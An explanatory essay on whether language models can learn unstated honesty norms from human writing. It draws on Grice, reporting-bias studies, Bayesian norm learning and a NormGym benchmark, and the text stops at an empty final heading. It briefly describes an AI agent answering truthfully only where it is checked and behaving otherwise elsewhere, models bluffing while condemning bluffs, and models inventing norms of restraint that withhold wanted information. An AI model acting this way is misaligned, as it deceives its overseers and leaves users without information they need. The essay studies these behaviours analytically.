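# Can language models learn unstated norms of honesty from human writing?

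## What are tacit honesty norms, and what would it mean for a model to learn them?

Honesty norms are people's expectations about how others talk about what they know. Many are tacit. People follow them, and object when someone breaks them, usually without stating them or saying how far they apply. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text by people who mostly kept to these norms, sometimes broke them and rarely explained them. A model might learn the norms themselves from this text, a description of them, or only the wording that goes with them, and it is not obvious which.

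Suppose a father writes to a parents' forum at midnight to ask how much of a fever medicine he can give his four-year-old. A woman half remembers the dose from giving it to her own son last winter. She replies that she isn't sure of the amount and would rather not guess, but that the leaflet or a night pharmacist will have it. Although he didn't ask and may not want to hear it, she adds that if the child has already had a cold remedy that evening, it may contain the same drug, so he should check before giving any more. She also knows from a private message that he is going through a divorce, but she doesn't mention it.

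Her warning about the cold remedy shows candour, which means saying what one believes when it matters to the listener, even if it is unwelcome. She admits ignorance when she says "I'm not sure". Leaving out the half-remembered figure and the divorce shows restraint, which means not claiming, volunteering or revealing more than one's evidence or the situation warrants. Nobody told her these rules when she joined. But if she had posted the figure as fact and been wrong, other members would have told her off within minutes, without needing to explain why.

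### Honesty and truthfulness

Honesty and accuracy can easily diverge, although everyday speech conflates them. Suppose the woman posts a figure she clearly remembers from an old leaflet, but the maker has since changed the strength. Her reply is honest but false. If a prankster posts a number he believes is wrong and it happens to be right, his reply is dishonest even though it is true.

*Truthful AI* (2021), a study of what standards AI speech should meet, defines honesty and truthfulness as separate logical conditions. A system is honest if it believes every statement it makes, and truthful if every statement it makes is true. It is "undeluded" if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs may not be. In practice the standard for "truthful" has to be looser, since hardly anyone makes many statements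 without an error, whereas complete honesty may be achievable.

The distinction matters most when someone tries to measure or train either property. *Representation Engineering* (2023) points out that a false answer can come from inability or from dishonesty. Checking only the facts doesn't show which. Researchers also need some access to what the model holds to be true, which they can sometimes get from its internal workings. Where they can't, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined".

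Training has the same problem, because developers can reward true answers only on matters they can check themselves. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as the agent's own best guess about what is true, and includes a theorem that an honest agent will be truthful if it is capable enough and knows its surroundings well enough. The theorem doesn't show that a truthful agent will be honest, so rewarding true answers may not produce honesty. An agent might give true answers wherever the developers can check, and do something else where they can't.

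Researchers also disagree about how much the word "honesty" should cover. Some equate it with accurate information, while others, as *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) recounts, also want an honest assistant to disclose the limits of its knowledge. *Truthful AI* favours truthfulness as the standard for AI because, as *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) summarizes the argument, a system required only to state its beliefs has an incentive to believe whatever would be convenient to say. *Honesty and Its Limits* itself argues that matching words to beliefs is too weak a standard, because a speaker who says only what she believes can still be dishonest by saying too little. For example, if the woman on the forum had thought of the cold remedy but not mentioned it, everything in her reply would still have matched her beliefs.

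### What a good reply requires

The usual source for this wider view is the philosopher H. P. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, who proposed that people in conversation expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the talk requires at that point. From this he drew a set of maxims, and those under two of his headings cover most of what happened on the forum. Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, and do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence. Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more so. The second part of Quality rules out the half-remembered figure. Quantity calls for the warning and excludes the divorce. (Grice had doubts about the "no more" half, since saying too much may only waste time, though he noted that it can also mislead.)

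The maxims can conflict. In Grice's example, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend of his lives. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is too vague to be useful, and the listener infers that the speaker lacks the evidence to be more exact. The speaker has admitted ignorance without using a hedge, an expression such as "perhaps" or "I think" that weakens a claim. Measuring honesty by counting hedges would miss this admission.

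Silence can be honest or dishonest, depending on how the speaker keeps it. A speaker may openly "opt out", as Grice puts it, by saying that his lips are sealed. If he instead quietly gives less information than the exchange requires, he is liable to mislead. The maxim of Quantity also affects what people write down, because they seldom state the obvious. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2021) discusses this habit as reporting bias.

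### Norms that people follow without stating

Grice's maxims describe what speakers expect of each other, but they don't explain what makes such an expectation a norm. Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* explains norms in terms of beliefs and preferences. She focuses on situations where people's interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. On a forum, for example, a bluffer gets quick credit for a confident answer, but if everybody bluffs the forum is worthless. Her opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, defines a rule as a social norm in a group if enough members know that it exists and applies to this kind of situation, and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it and expect them to do the same. Rewards or punishments may back up that expectation.

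Bicchieri's definition requires members to "know" a rule even when nobody states it. She says the definition reconstructs the logic of norm-following and does not describe what people consciously think. The beliefs and preferences in it are dispositions, which may become apparent only when something disrupts them. Her example is truth-telling. A man who tells the truth almost automatically may decide, when asked, that it would be stupid to go on doing so in a world of systematic liars. If so, his honesty was conditional all along, though he did not know it until he was asked.

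Bicchieri distinguishes social norms, which people follow depending on what they expect of others, from moral rules, which they may keep regardless. A model that accurately learned a social norm of honesty from text would learn this condition too, and might be honest only among honest people. Bicchieri also notes that when a norm forbids something, observers usually see nothing, and they cannot tell from the absence alone whether a prohibition explains it. A reader of the forum thread, for example, would never learn that the woman knew about the divorce.

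Some of what the woman did would be hard to put into words. "Don't lie" is easy to state, but it is harder to state how sure one must be before posting a dose, compared with a recipe for soup. The standard reference is Michael Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962), which starts from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can keep his balance with no idea, or the wrong idea, of how he does it. Medical students can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook, but the lists are useless to them until they have practised at the bedside. Teachers can help, but Polanyi argues that their instructions always leave a gap, which the pupil has to close by discovering something the teacher could not tell him. In a passage quoted in Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, Polanyi describes how an apprentice watches and copies the master, and so picks up rules that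 even the master does not explicitly know.

That gives some reason to hope that a model could learn honesty from examples. However, unlike an apprentice, who sees the master at work, a model has only what the master wrote.

Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, distinguishes knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and argues that no amount of the first is enough for the second. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them, but still plays badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to apply maxims would not help, since he would have to apply that one as well, and so on without end. The same is true of conduct, where people can give good advice without knowing how to behave,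 or behave well without having any advice to give.

Philosophers have since contested the regress argument. One reply is that people can use knowledge without first contemplating it, as when they open a door without thinking about the doorknob. Later versions of the argument don't rely on contemplation, but philosophers dispute those too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes the rival view that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, in which the knower grasps a fact in a distinctively practical way. Critics find this "practical way" obscure. The dispute hardly matters for the present question, because both sides accept the example behind the argument, in which someone watches a swimmer, learns that this is a way to swim, and still can't swim.

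### How a language model learns

A language model starts out as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, developers run it over a vast body of mostly human writing. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the one that actually came next more probable. If seventy of every hundred forum replies like the woman's go on to mention a pharmacist, the best prediction gives that continuation about 70%. The procedure doesn't check whether a dose is right or whether a writer meant what she wrote. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It has learned to imitate many types of speaker, or personas, so it may answer the father's question like a careful nurse or like a blusterer. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards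 to turn the base model into an assistant, using example answers, human ratings or automatic rewards. Both phases shape the assistant, so when it admits that it doesn't know something, we can't tell from the admission alone which phase taught it to.

### Three things a model might acquire

The distinctions above suggest three different things that a model could take away from all this text.

- (a) The verbal surface: the wording that usually accompanies honest speech, whether or not it matches what the speaker knows. The model puts hedges, and strengtheners such as "I'm certain", where human writers tend to put them.
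- (b) A model of the norm: enough grasp of what honesty requires to describe it, to predict what an honest person would say and to foresee when others will object.
- (c) A disposition to follow the norm: what the model itself says depends on what it holds to be true, how firmly it holds it and what the listener needs.

A test can separate (a) from (b) by keeping the wording fixed and changing the facts around it. For example, two forum replies might both read "I'm not sure, but I think it's one spoonful". One writer half remembers, while the other has the leaflet open in front of her and feigns doubt so that nobody can blame her later. A model that has learned only the verbal surface has no reason to treat the two differently, but a model with (b) can pick out the misleading reply and predict how the forum would react if it found out. It should also recognise that an answer like "somewhere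 in the South of France" implies the speaker doesn't know exactly where, even though it contains no hedge. The test cases have to be new, because Grice's examples have been in textbooks for decades and a model could repeat the commentary on them. Even then, the difference between (a) and (b) is a matter of degree, and depends on how far the model's correct judgements extend to unfamiliar situations.

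Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, make a related distinction between a statistical regularity in behavior, which an observer can learn directly by watching, and a norm, which the observer has to infer as a hidden cause of what people do. Hedges in medical threads are a regularity, but the reason for them isn't written in the threads.

Outcome (b) is plausible on its face. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can learn experts' tacit knowledge from their decisions and put it into words, including knowledge the experts have trouble articulating. But a model that does this is like Ryle's adviser, who can say what good conduct consists in but may not behave well himself. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Céline Budding (2025) goes further, arguing that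 language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which is roughly an inner structure that causes and explains the outputs although no explicit rule is stored anywhere. If she is right, a model could hold a norm without holding any statement of it, though such a structure might still serve only to predict how honest people talk.

The test for (c) therefore has to examine the model's own answers when nobody has mentioned honesty. It can use one question that the model always answers correctly and another that it cannot answer, in a setting where a confident reply to either would be better received. A model with the disposition answers the first plainly and admits ignorance on the second. A model that has only (b) may bluff on the second, then condemn the same bluff when it is attributed to someone else. This mismatch between the norm a model endorses and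 what it does is called the say-do gap.

A model need not reach the three outcomes in order. Ryle's sharp pupil argues well without having heard of formal logic, and a model could in principle have (c) while describing the norm clumsily. For a base model, it is unclear which of its many voices would count as "its own speech". *Honesty and Its Limits* raises a more basic objection, that honesty is tied to trust and so applies only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons. This objection affects whether a model with (c) should be called "honest", but it doesn't affect the test, which checks only whether what the model says follows what it holds to be true.

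The harder problem is telling a disposition from a habit that happens to suit the situation. Ryle distinguished drill, which can teach a circus seal complicated tricks, from training, which produces someone who can judge and correct his own performance. Post-training could drill a model to end every medical answer with advice to ask a pharmacist. In response to the father's question, that advice would look like restraint. If he had pasted in the whole leaflet and asked what dose was printed there, the same advice would look less like restraint.

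## What does writing reveal about norms that it does not state?

People often state the general rule that one should be honest. Proverbs recommend honesty, professional codes require it, and many forums forbid misleading advice. Witnesses in many courts swear to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth". Training data drawn from a large share of human writing will include many statements of this rule, so honesty in general is hardly an unstated norm.

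People rarely write down how a norm of honesty applies in practice, such as how sure someone should be before posting a drug dose. A witness can't tell the court everything she knows, and the oath doesn't specify when an omission becomes misleading. A model must learn these limits from what people write when they follow the norm, break it or object to a breach, but writing is a skewed record of what people do.

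### What people leave out

Because of reporting bias, how often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme showed this in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), using counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 17 times as often as "exhaled", and plane crashes got more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles in the United States crashed about 650 times as often per mile. The paper's explanation is that writers leave out what readers already know or can work out, and focus on what readers will find interesting.

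Gordon and Van Durme counted 368,922 instances of "was late" and 23,997 of "was on time." People expect punctuality, so they write mostly about lateness. They probably also write "he lied to me" more often than "he answered truthfully," because they expect honesty too, though Gordon and Van Durme didn't count phrases about honesty.

Writing contains honest conduct itself, because people tell the truth in writing, whereas it can only describe punctual conduct such as catching a train. The woman's reply on the parents' forum is an example of honest speech whether or not anyone calls it honest. Such examples help the model with honesty, but not with what people hold back, such as the father's divorce.

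### Whether larger models make up for it

A model that learns to predict text might inherit the bias. Colour is a convenient test because researchers can ask people what colour things are. Paik and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate how often each of 521 everyday objects comes in each of 11 colours, then compared the ratings with books and with language models. In Google's collection of books, "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana", since writers mention the colour mostly when it is unusual. For objects with one typical colour, the most common colour in the book counts matched people's first choice 43.9% of the time. The best of the early models did no better, at 42.9%. In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) extended the test to shape, material and size. They found that bigger models did not do better,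 although all the models they tested were small by later standards.

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "It is known that most bananas have the color", and compared the probabilities of 11 colours as the next word. After five worked examples, the largest version of GPT-3 chose the right colour for 82.3% of the single-colour objects, and the largest version of Google's PaLM for 80.8%. As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion adjustable numbers, its answers across all the objects moved closer to people's ratings and slightly further from the word counts.

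So the larger models weren't just repeating the colour word that most often appears next to "banana". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that longer passages may state the typical colour, and that a larger model may simply have memorised more of them. Either way, the evidence for the typical colour was in the text.

Ordinary events are harder for language models than colours. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested whether base models gave a higher probability to the more plausible of two sentences. They did so 93% to 98% of the time for pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". For pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", where the second sentence is unlikely rather than impossible, they were correct 74% to 84% of the time, compared with 95% for people. Larger models were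 closer to human accuracy but did not reach it. Judging how sure to be before posting a dose seems more like the second kind of pair, because it is a matter of degree.

More recent results are mixed. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) found that models' probabilities distinguish between baking a cake in an oven (probable), an airfryer (improbable), a freezer (impossible) and a sigh (inconceivable). But *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that models cannot reliably tell possible events from impossible ones when the possible event is atypical and related words don't indicate the answer. Some of the earlier success may therefore have come from recognising what is typical.

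People seldom write "there are no parrots" under a photograph of a dog and a cat. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate that only about 0.1% of the captions in a very large web collection contain a negation that describes the picture. Captions also tend to omit counts, positions, and what came before or after. Across 32 models trained on captioned pictures, increasing the data and model size helped only slightly with negation and not at all with temporal order. Explicitly asking people for the missing information worked much better, raising the number of captions with a relevant negation from 2 in 100 under ordinary instructions to 52 in 100.

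Commercial models from 2024 did far better on counts and positions, but GPT-4o scored 22% on negation, where random guessing gets 25%. Their makers don't publish the training data, so it is hard to say what helped. The colour result probably differs because the missing facts, such as that bananas are yellow, appear elsewhere in the training data.

A model may fail to use a fact it has learned. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models everyday problems with distracting details, such as numbers, and an unstated requirement, such as getting the car itself to the car wash. The models often overlooked the requirement but could often supply it once the researchers dropped the original framing.

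### The traces of an unstated norm

Gordon and Van Durme also suggested where to look for knowledge that nobody states outright. "Both my legs hurt" takes it for granted that a person has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" reveals what the speaker expected. A sentence like "he'd never tried it, but he recommended it anyway" works the same way for a norm, since the "but" and the "anyway" make sense only if people normally recommend what they know. On a forum, such traces come in several forms:

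- Ordinary conduct, meaning the replies themselves. These are by far the most plentiful, but a sincere reply and a bluff can be identical.
- Rebukes, such as "don't guess at doses". They show that someone objected, though often without showing how much certainty would have satisfied them.
- Corrections, such as "Edit: I've found the leaflet and I was wrong". The writer treats the error as something that needs putting right, and the two versions show how her belief changed.
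- Apologies. "Sorry, I should have said I only heard this from a friend" is unusually informative, because it gives what the writer knew alongside what she now thinks she owed the reader.
- Stories about liars. A narrator can report a character's thoughts, so the reader learns both what the liar knew and what he said. But stories favour dramatic lies, and few novels turn on someone sounding slightly too sure about a train time.

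Traces of a norm, such as rebukes and apologies, may teach a model more than their literal content, as the title of *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) suggests. But most of these traces appear only after somebody has noticed a breach. A bluff that nobody catches draws no rebuke, and the person who bluffed has little reason to apologise.

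### What the speaker knew

Honesty is a relation between a speaker's words and what she knew when she used them. Text usually records only the words, whereas many writers have recorded facts such as the colour of a banana.

Suppose 100 parents answer the same question about a dose, and 70 of them know the answer. On one forum, the 70 state it flatly and the other 30 hedge. On a second forum, people hedge at random, so the 30 who hedge include 21 who know the answer and 9 who don't. Both forums contain 70 flat answers and 30 hedged ones, but a hedge indicates ignorance only on the first. A model that predicts only the wording would predict 70% flat answers and 30% hedged ones for both, which matches the actual proportions exactly.

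Let k be what a speaker knows and w the wording she chooses. A norm of honesty limits P(w | k), the probability that she chooses a wording given what she knows. The text reveals only P(w), which is the sum of P(w | k) × P(k) over all the states of knowledge she might be in. Many different habits of speech, both honest and dishonest, produce the same P(w).

But a forum contains doses as well as hedges, and a model may have learned the right dose from thousands of leaflets. It can then compare that dose with the ones in the posts. If the parents who know are right and the others are wrong, every flat answer on the first forum is correct, while on the second only 49 of the 70 are. Learning this difference improves the model's predictions, because on the first forum a hedge helps to predict a wrong number. This is probably the best reason to think that pretraining could link hedges to ignorance.

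This comparison has limits. Accuracy is only a stand-in for knowledge, and the woman would be honest but wrong if her leaflet were out of date. Often there is also no record to check her statements against, such as when she says what she remembers from last winter, what her doctor told her, or that she has tried the product she recommends. Listeners depend most on a speaker's honesty in these cases because they can't check for themselves.

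Even sincere speakers choose their words based on more than what they know. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on how people express doubt, describes speakers who hedge out of politeness, because the listener has higher status, or because the consequences are serious, and others who strengthen a claim to persuade. A nurse who writes "I think you may want to halve that" may be quite certain but not want to embarrass a stranger. Words for uncertainty are also vague, and studies have found people using and understanding "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%.

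### Who writes at all

Text also leaves out most of the people who could have written something. Imagine that a thousand parents read the father's question. Forty know the dose and post it, ten half remember it and post an answer anyway, and 950 don't know and scroll on. Silence is a good way to handle ignorance on a forum, but it leaves the thread with fifty answers and almost no "I don't know". A model trained on the thread would learn that a question about a dose leads to an answer, although 95% of the readers didn't give one. A chatbot can't stay silent as those readers did, because it has to produce some reply.

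This selection effect is an inference, and the numbers are invented. Measuring it would require counting how many people read a question and how many of them knew the answer, and the thread contains neither count. In a loose parallel, Gordon and Van Durme found that "won the race" occurs six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners. The effect should be weaker in court transcripts and interviews, where people can't silently skip a question and "I don't know" is written down.

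### Certain questions and uncertain answers

Question-and-answer sites show who knows what more clearly than most text does, because the person asking usually lacks the answer and the person replying usually claims to have it. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted a dozen phrases in posts from Stack Exchange, a network of such sites, within the Pile, a widely used collection of pretraining text. They found that the people asking sounded surer than the people replying, though one might expect the opposite. The table gives occurrences per million words. The second and fourth rows are calculated from their counts.

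| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 222.3 | 436.2 |
| Hedges without "I think" | 60.1 | 133.5 |
| Strengtheners | 279.6 | 103.7 |
| Strengtheners without "I know" | 34.4 | 34.7 |

The gap in hedges is solid because it remains when "I think" is excluded. The gap in strengtheners comes entirely from "I know", and people asking a question may use that phrase only to introduce what they already understand ("I know how to open the file, but..."), not to claim that they know the answer.

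Zhou and colleagues also read samples by hand. People asking questions often used "I'm sure" while admitting ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". People answering often used "I think" to give an instruction or a correction politely. Only three of 100 uses of "100%" expressed complete certainty, while 22 expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure".

A model that copied this pattern would learn to hedge whenever it answered a question, whether or not it knew the answer. It would put "I think" before facts it had right as readily as before guesses, because people on these sites use the phrase partly to be tactful when they help someone. The model would learn the wording of honesty quite accurately without learning to use it to show how sure it is.

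There is some evidence that models copy how people use phrases of certainty and doubt. When Zhou and colleagues added such phrases to trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 47% correctly after hedges and 40% after strengtheners. They suggest that confident wording resembles the text of questions, and hedged wording the text of answers. This explanation fits the phrase counts, but they didn't test it by changing the training text, and for GPT-4 on one set of questions the gap was only 82% to 79%. Ulmer and colleagues found that the mix of certainty phrases differs between news, books, scientific papers and Reddit, and that the phrases most common in such text also tend to be common in commercial models' answers. They couldn't confirm that the models had trained on those texts.

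*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) directly tested whether models express doubt when they lack knowledge, using models that had not been trained on human preferences. GPT-2, a small English model from 2019, used phrases such as "I'm not sure" in roughly 4% of its answers to both familiar and unfamiliar questions, although its predictions were measurably worse on the unfamiliar ones. The paper concludes that training text alone determines how often a model voices doubt, but 30 English questions and a few small models are limited evidence for such a broad claim. Its most telling case is a model trained on classical Chinese, a literature in which officials addressing the throne wrote "this foolish minister does not know" as a courtesy. The model reproduced this formula on topics it knew well but made things up on unfamiliar ones, where it had no such formula to copy.

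## Can a norm be inferred from conduct and reactions alone?

A newcomer to the parents' forum reads five threads in a row in which someone who doesn't know the right dose declines to guess. Nobody explains why. The forum may have a norm against guessing, or each of the five may not have wanted to look foolish. A single norm would account for all five cases, while it would be a bit of a coincidence if five people had the same private motive. Bayesian inference does this reasoning with probabilities. The learner gives each explanation a starting probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well the explanation predicted what people did.

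### A shared norm or private wishes

Tan and Ong built a model of this kind and compared it with the judgements of 200 Americans. The model has an actor, who can follow or break a possible norm, and a judge, who sees any breach and can object or stay quiet. Each has private desires, but if there is a norm, it applies to both. This helps the learner distinguish the effects of norms from those of desires, because it can combine evidence about a norm from everyone it observes but can infer little about one diner's desires from another's.

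In one of the study's two stories, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray return station and leaves the tray behind. Casey, who has been watching, either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. The other story has the same structure, but the actor drops crumpled paper in the street. Participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after they saw the breach, but their estimate rose if they then saw the rebuke. The model predicted both changes.

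The best version of the model, in which a norm affects both what people want and what they do, had an average correlation of 0.94 with participants' ratings. For littering, removing the norm from the model cut the correlation to 0.77, and removing the desires cut it to 0.46. But for the trays, a model with desires alone did as well as the full one, so the evidence for including norms comes mainly from the littering story. Before seeing anyone act, many participants were also already sure that the norm existed. Tan and Ong recommend repeating the experiment in a more alien setting, where people have no idea what the norms might be.

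### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The possible norm is "do not assert without evidence", and the learner starts with a probability of 0.2 that the forum has it. Among members who lack evidence, 90% comply by asserting nothing if the norm exists, and 50% assert nothing for other reasons if it doesn't. Each compliant act is therefore 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely if the norm exists as if it doesn't.

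The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Each compliant act multiplies the odds by 1.8, so after five of them:

0.25 × 1.8⁵ ≈ 4.7, which is a probability of about 0.83.

Then a sixth member guesses a dose. Only 10% of members without evidence would guess if the norm exists, compared with 50% if it doesn't, so the learner's belief in the norm falls to about 0.49. Someone then rebukes the guesser. Suppose 75% of guesses draw a rebuke if the norm exists, but only 1% if it doesn't. The learner's belief rises to about 0.99, because the guess and the rebuke together are 15 times more likely under the norm. If everyone had ignored the guess, belief would have dropped to 0.19, slightly below where it started.

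Silence can be hard to interpret. In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Olson and Forbus (2022) imagine a child on a first visit to a restaurant who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor. Nobody reacts, so the child can't tell whether throwing shells there is optional or expected of everyone. They also warn against treating common behavior as approved, since cheating is common and few people would call it permissible. A learner that only counted acts would wrongly conclude that cheating is approved.

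So far, the example has assumed that the learner can see who has evidence. On a real forum it sees only posts, which seldom show what the writer knew. Suppose posts therefore look compliant 55% of the time under the norm and 50% of the time without it. Each compliant-looking post is then only 1.1 times as likely under the norm as without it, and five of them raise belief in the norm from 0.2 to just 0.29. A rebuke such as "you're guessing" is especially useful because it also reveals that the person being rebuked lacked evidence. If an exchange like this is still 15 times as likely under the norm as without it, it raises belief from 0.29 to 0.86.

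The learner could also compensate for weak evidence by using more posts. It would need 31 of these posts to reach 0.83, and a pretraining collection could contain millions. But this works only if the learner knows how people would post without the norm. If it can't tell whether the baseline is 50% or 55%, more posts only confirm more precisely that 55% of them look careful. A forum of naturally cautious people with no norm would explain that equally well.

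### Many possible norms at once

A newcomer to a real community has to consider many possible norms. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) gave a Bayesian learner 68 candidate norms in a computer game. Players in the game collect apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced players followed up to five norms, such as a duty for cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted. No player punished another, and the learner only observed the others' behavior, assuming that they all knew and shared the norms.

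It picked up most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier systems that learned habits from punishment took millions. But it also picked up many norms that didn't exist. With five real norms in force, it ended up adopting 83% of them on average, but only 32% of the norms it adopted were real. With one real norm in force, only 6% of the norms it adopted were real.

Some of these errors arose because the method assessed each candidate norm separately, so finding a real norm didn't lower the learner's belief in similar ones that would have explained the same behaviour. Others came from the evidence. Because cleaners kept the river fairly clean, players rarely moved about while it was more than 55% polluted, and the learner inferred that moving was forbidden at those times. The learner also underestimated a real norm, the farmers' duty to pay their cleaner in apples. Farmers had to run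 after the cleaner to pay and often failed, which looked much like having no duty to pay, so the learner's belief in this norm averaged only 0.4 at the end.

Both mistakes could easily arise with honesty. Like the farmer's duty, giving a friend bad news is hard, and people put it off or do it badly. A learner that took every failure as evidence against the norm would underestimate how much candour people expect. With restraint, the learner might see a norm where there is only circumstance. Nobody on the forum mentions the father's divorce, but nearly everyone there is silent because they don't know about it.

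Obligations were also harder to pass on. In another experiment, players "died" after a fixed time and novices replaced them. The prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when players lived for only 50 steps, but the players gradually forgot their obligations even with lifespans of 600 steps. One reason is that each obligation applied only to certain roles, so a novice had few examples to learn from.

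### Normative competence

Oldenburg and Tan designed their learner to look for norms, but nobody designs a language model that way. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell define normative competence as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to particular behaviour and adjust future actions accordingly. A sanction is any response that penalises the behaviour, from mockery to exclusion. They argue that developers can't supply this ability by loading a fixed set of norms in advance, because norms have gaps and change over time.

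Hadfield and her co-authors distinguish competence from normative compliance, which is adherence to the norms. A good swindler may be very competent, because he knows exactly what would make people shun him. The essay also draws on Adam Smith's idea that a moral person tries to avoid deserving blame, whether or not anyone blames him. This matters for honesty because a learner that only predicted sanctions would have no reason to avoid a lie that nobody would detect.

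Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested how well language models can work out an unknown norm. The model controls a newcomer in a simulated café, laid out as a grid, and has to complete two goals in order, such as taking a seat and then leaving. Scripted characters in orange, green or blue shirts pursue goals of their own. All of them, including the newcomer, are subject to one hidden norm. Li and colleagues wrote 50 such norms and made them arbitrary, so that a model couldn't just recall them from its training. They fall into four families:

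- Access: where people may go. For example, nobody may leave through the bottom door.
- Procedure: how or when they may act. For example, people may move only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination: how they queue. For example, the line starts one step to the left and then runs straight back from the counter.
- Allocation: who gets what. For example, people in orange sit at the top left and people in green at the bottom left.

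When a character breaks the norm, a red cross appears beside it for one step. The newcomer also loses 20 points for each violation, twice what it earns for reaching a goal. At least one of the scripted characters ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe some violations.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn, during which the model updates a written guess about the norm. Li and colleagues then freeze the guess and set new tasks in which the shortest route always breaks the norm. "Joint success" means completing both goals without any violations. The table gives joint success in the café as a percentage.

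| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best human result per norm (25 norms) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

Four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 44.0% to 90.7% once Li and colleagues stated the norm, which indicates that it had failed mostly because it didn't know the norm. Opus 5 did nearly as well in buildings it had never seen (51.3%), so what it learned wasn't tied to the café's layout.

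Li and colleagues included human participants to check that people could solve the tasks, and the human figure confirms this. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, which makes about four people per norm. Because only the best performer on each norm counted, the figure doesn't show that an ordinary person would beat Opus 5.

### Learning from other people's mistakes

The models' guesses about the norm improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though violations continued to provide evidence. Guesses improved most after the model's own violations and less after those of other characters. Watching others comply made almost no difference. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that nobody may move within six squares of someone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other characters made 173 such moves without a penalty. NormGym marks every violation with a cross,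 so one of these moves was enough to refute the rule. The model revised the rule only when it received a penalty itself. People who took the test mostly reported learning from watching others, or from a mixture of that and their own mistakes.

Some of this difference may come from how Li and colleagues set up the models' memory. The prompts included a written notice when the model had just received a penalty, and its memory kept up to five of its earlier penalties. Another character's penalty appeared only as a red cross in the picture for that step, and was lost unless the model wrote it down in its reasoning or its guess. The 173 moves are harder to explain this way, because the memory listed where everyone had been over the previous ten steps.

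The models also invented norms, much as Oldenburg and Tan's learner did. When Li and colleagues split Opus 5's final guesses into separate rules, 43% of the rules were unrelated to the real norm. For example, the model correctly inferred that the queue bends to the left, then added a required exit route and several areas to keep clear. Such rules may do little harm if they add only a few steps to the model's task. But an assistant that invented norms of restraint might withhold things people want to know.

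Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best results came from training it both to choose permitted moves and to judge whether other characters' moves broke the norm. This raised joint success from 0% to 13.7%, or 7 of 51 test episodes, but the model still barely revised its guesses after seeing what others did.

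Training the model only on the judgements raised its accuracy on unfamiliar norms from 53.4% to 79.9%, where guessing would get 50%, but joint success stayed at 0%. This resembles a say-do gap, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because this version wasn't trained to move around the café. It reached fewer than a quarter of its goals, so it had little chance of joint success whatever it had learned about the norm.

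### Inferring a norm or copying everything

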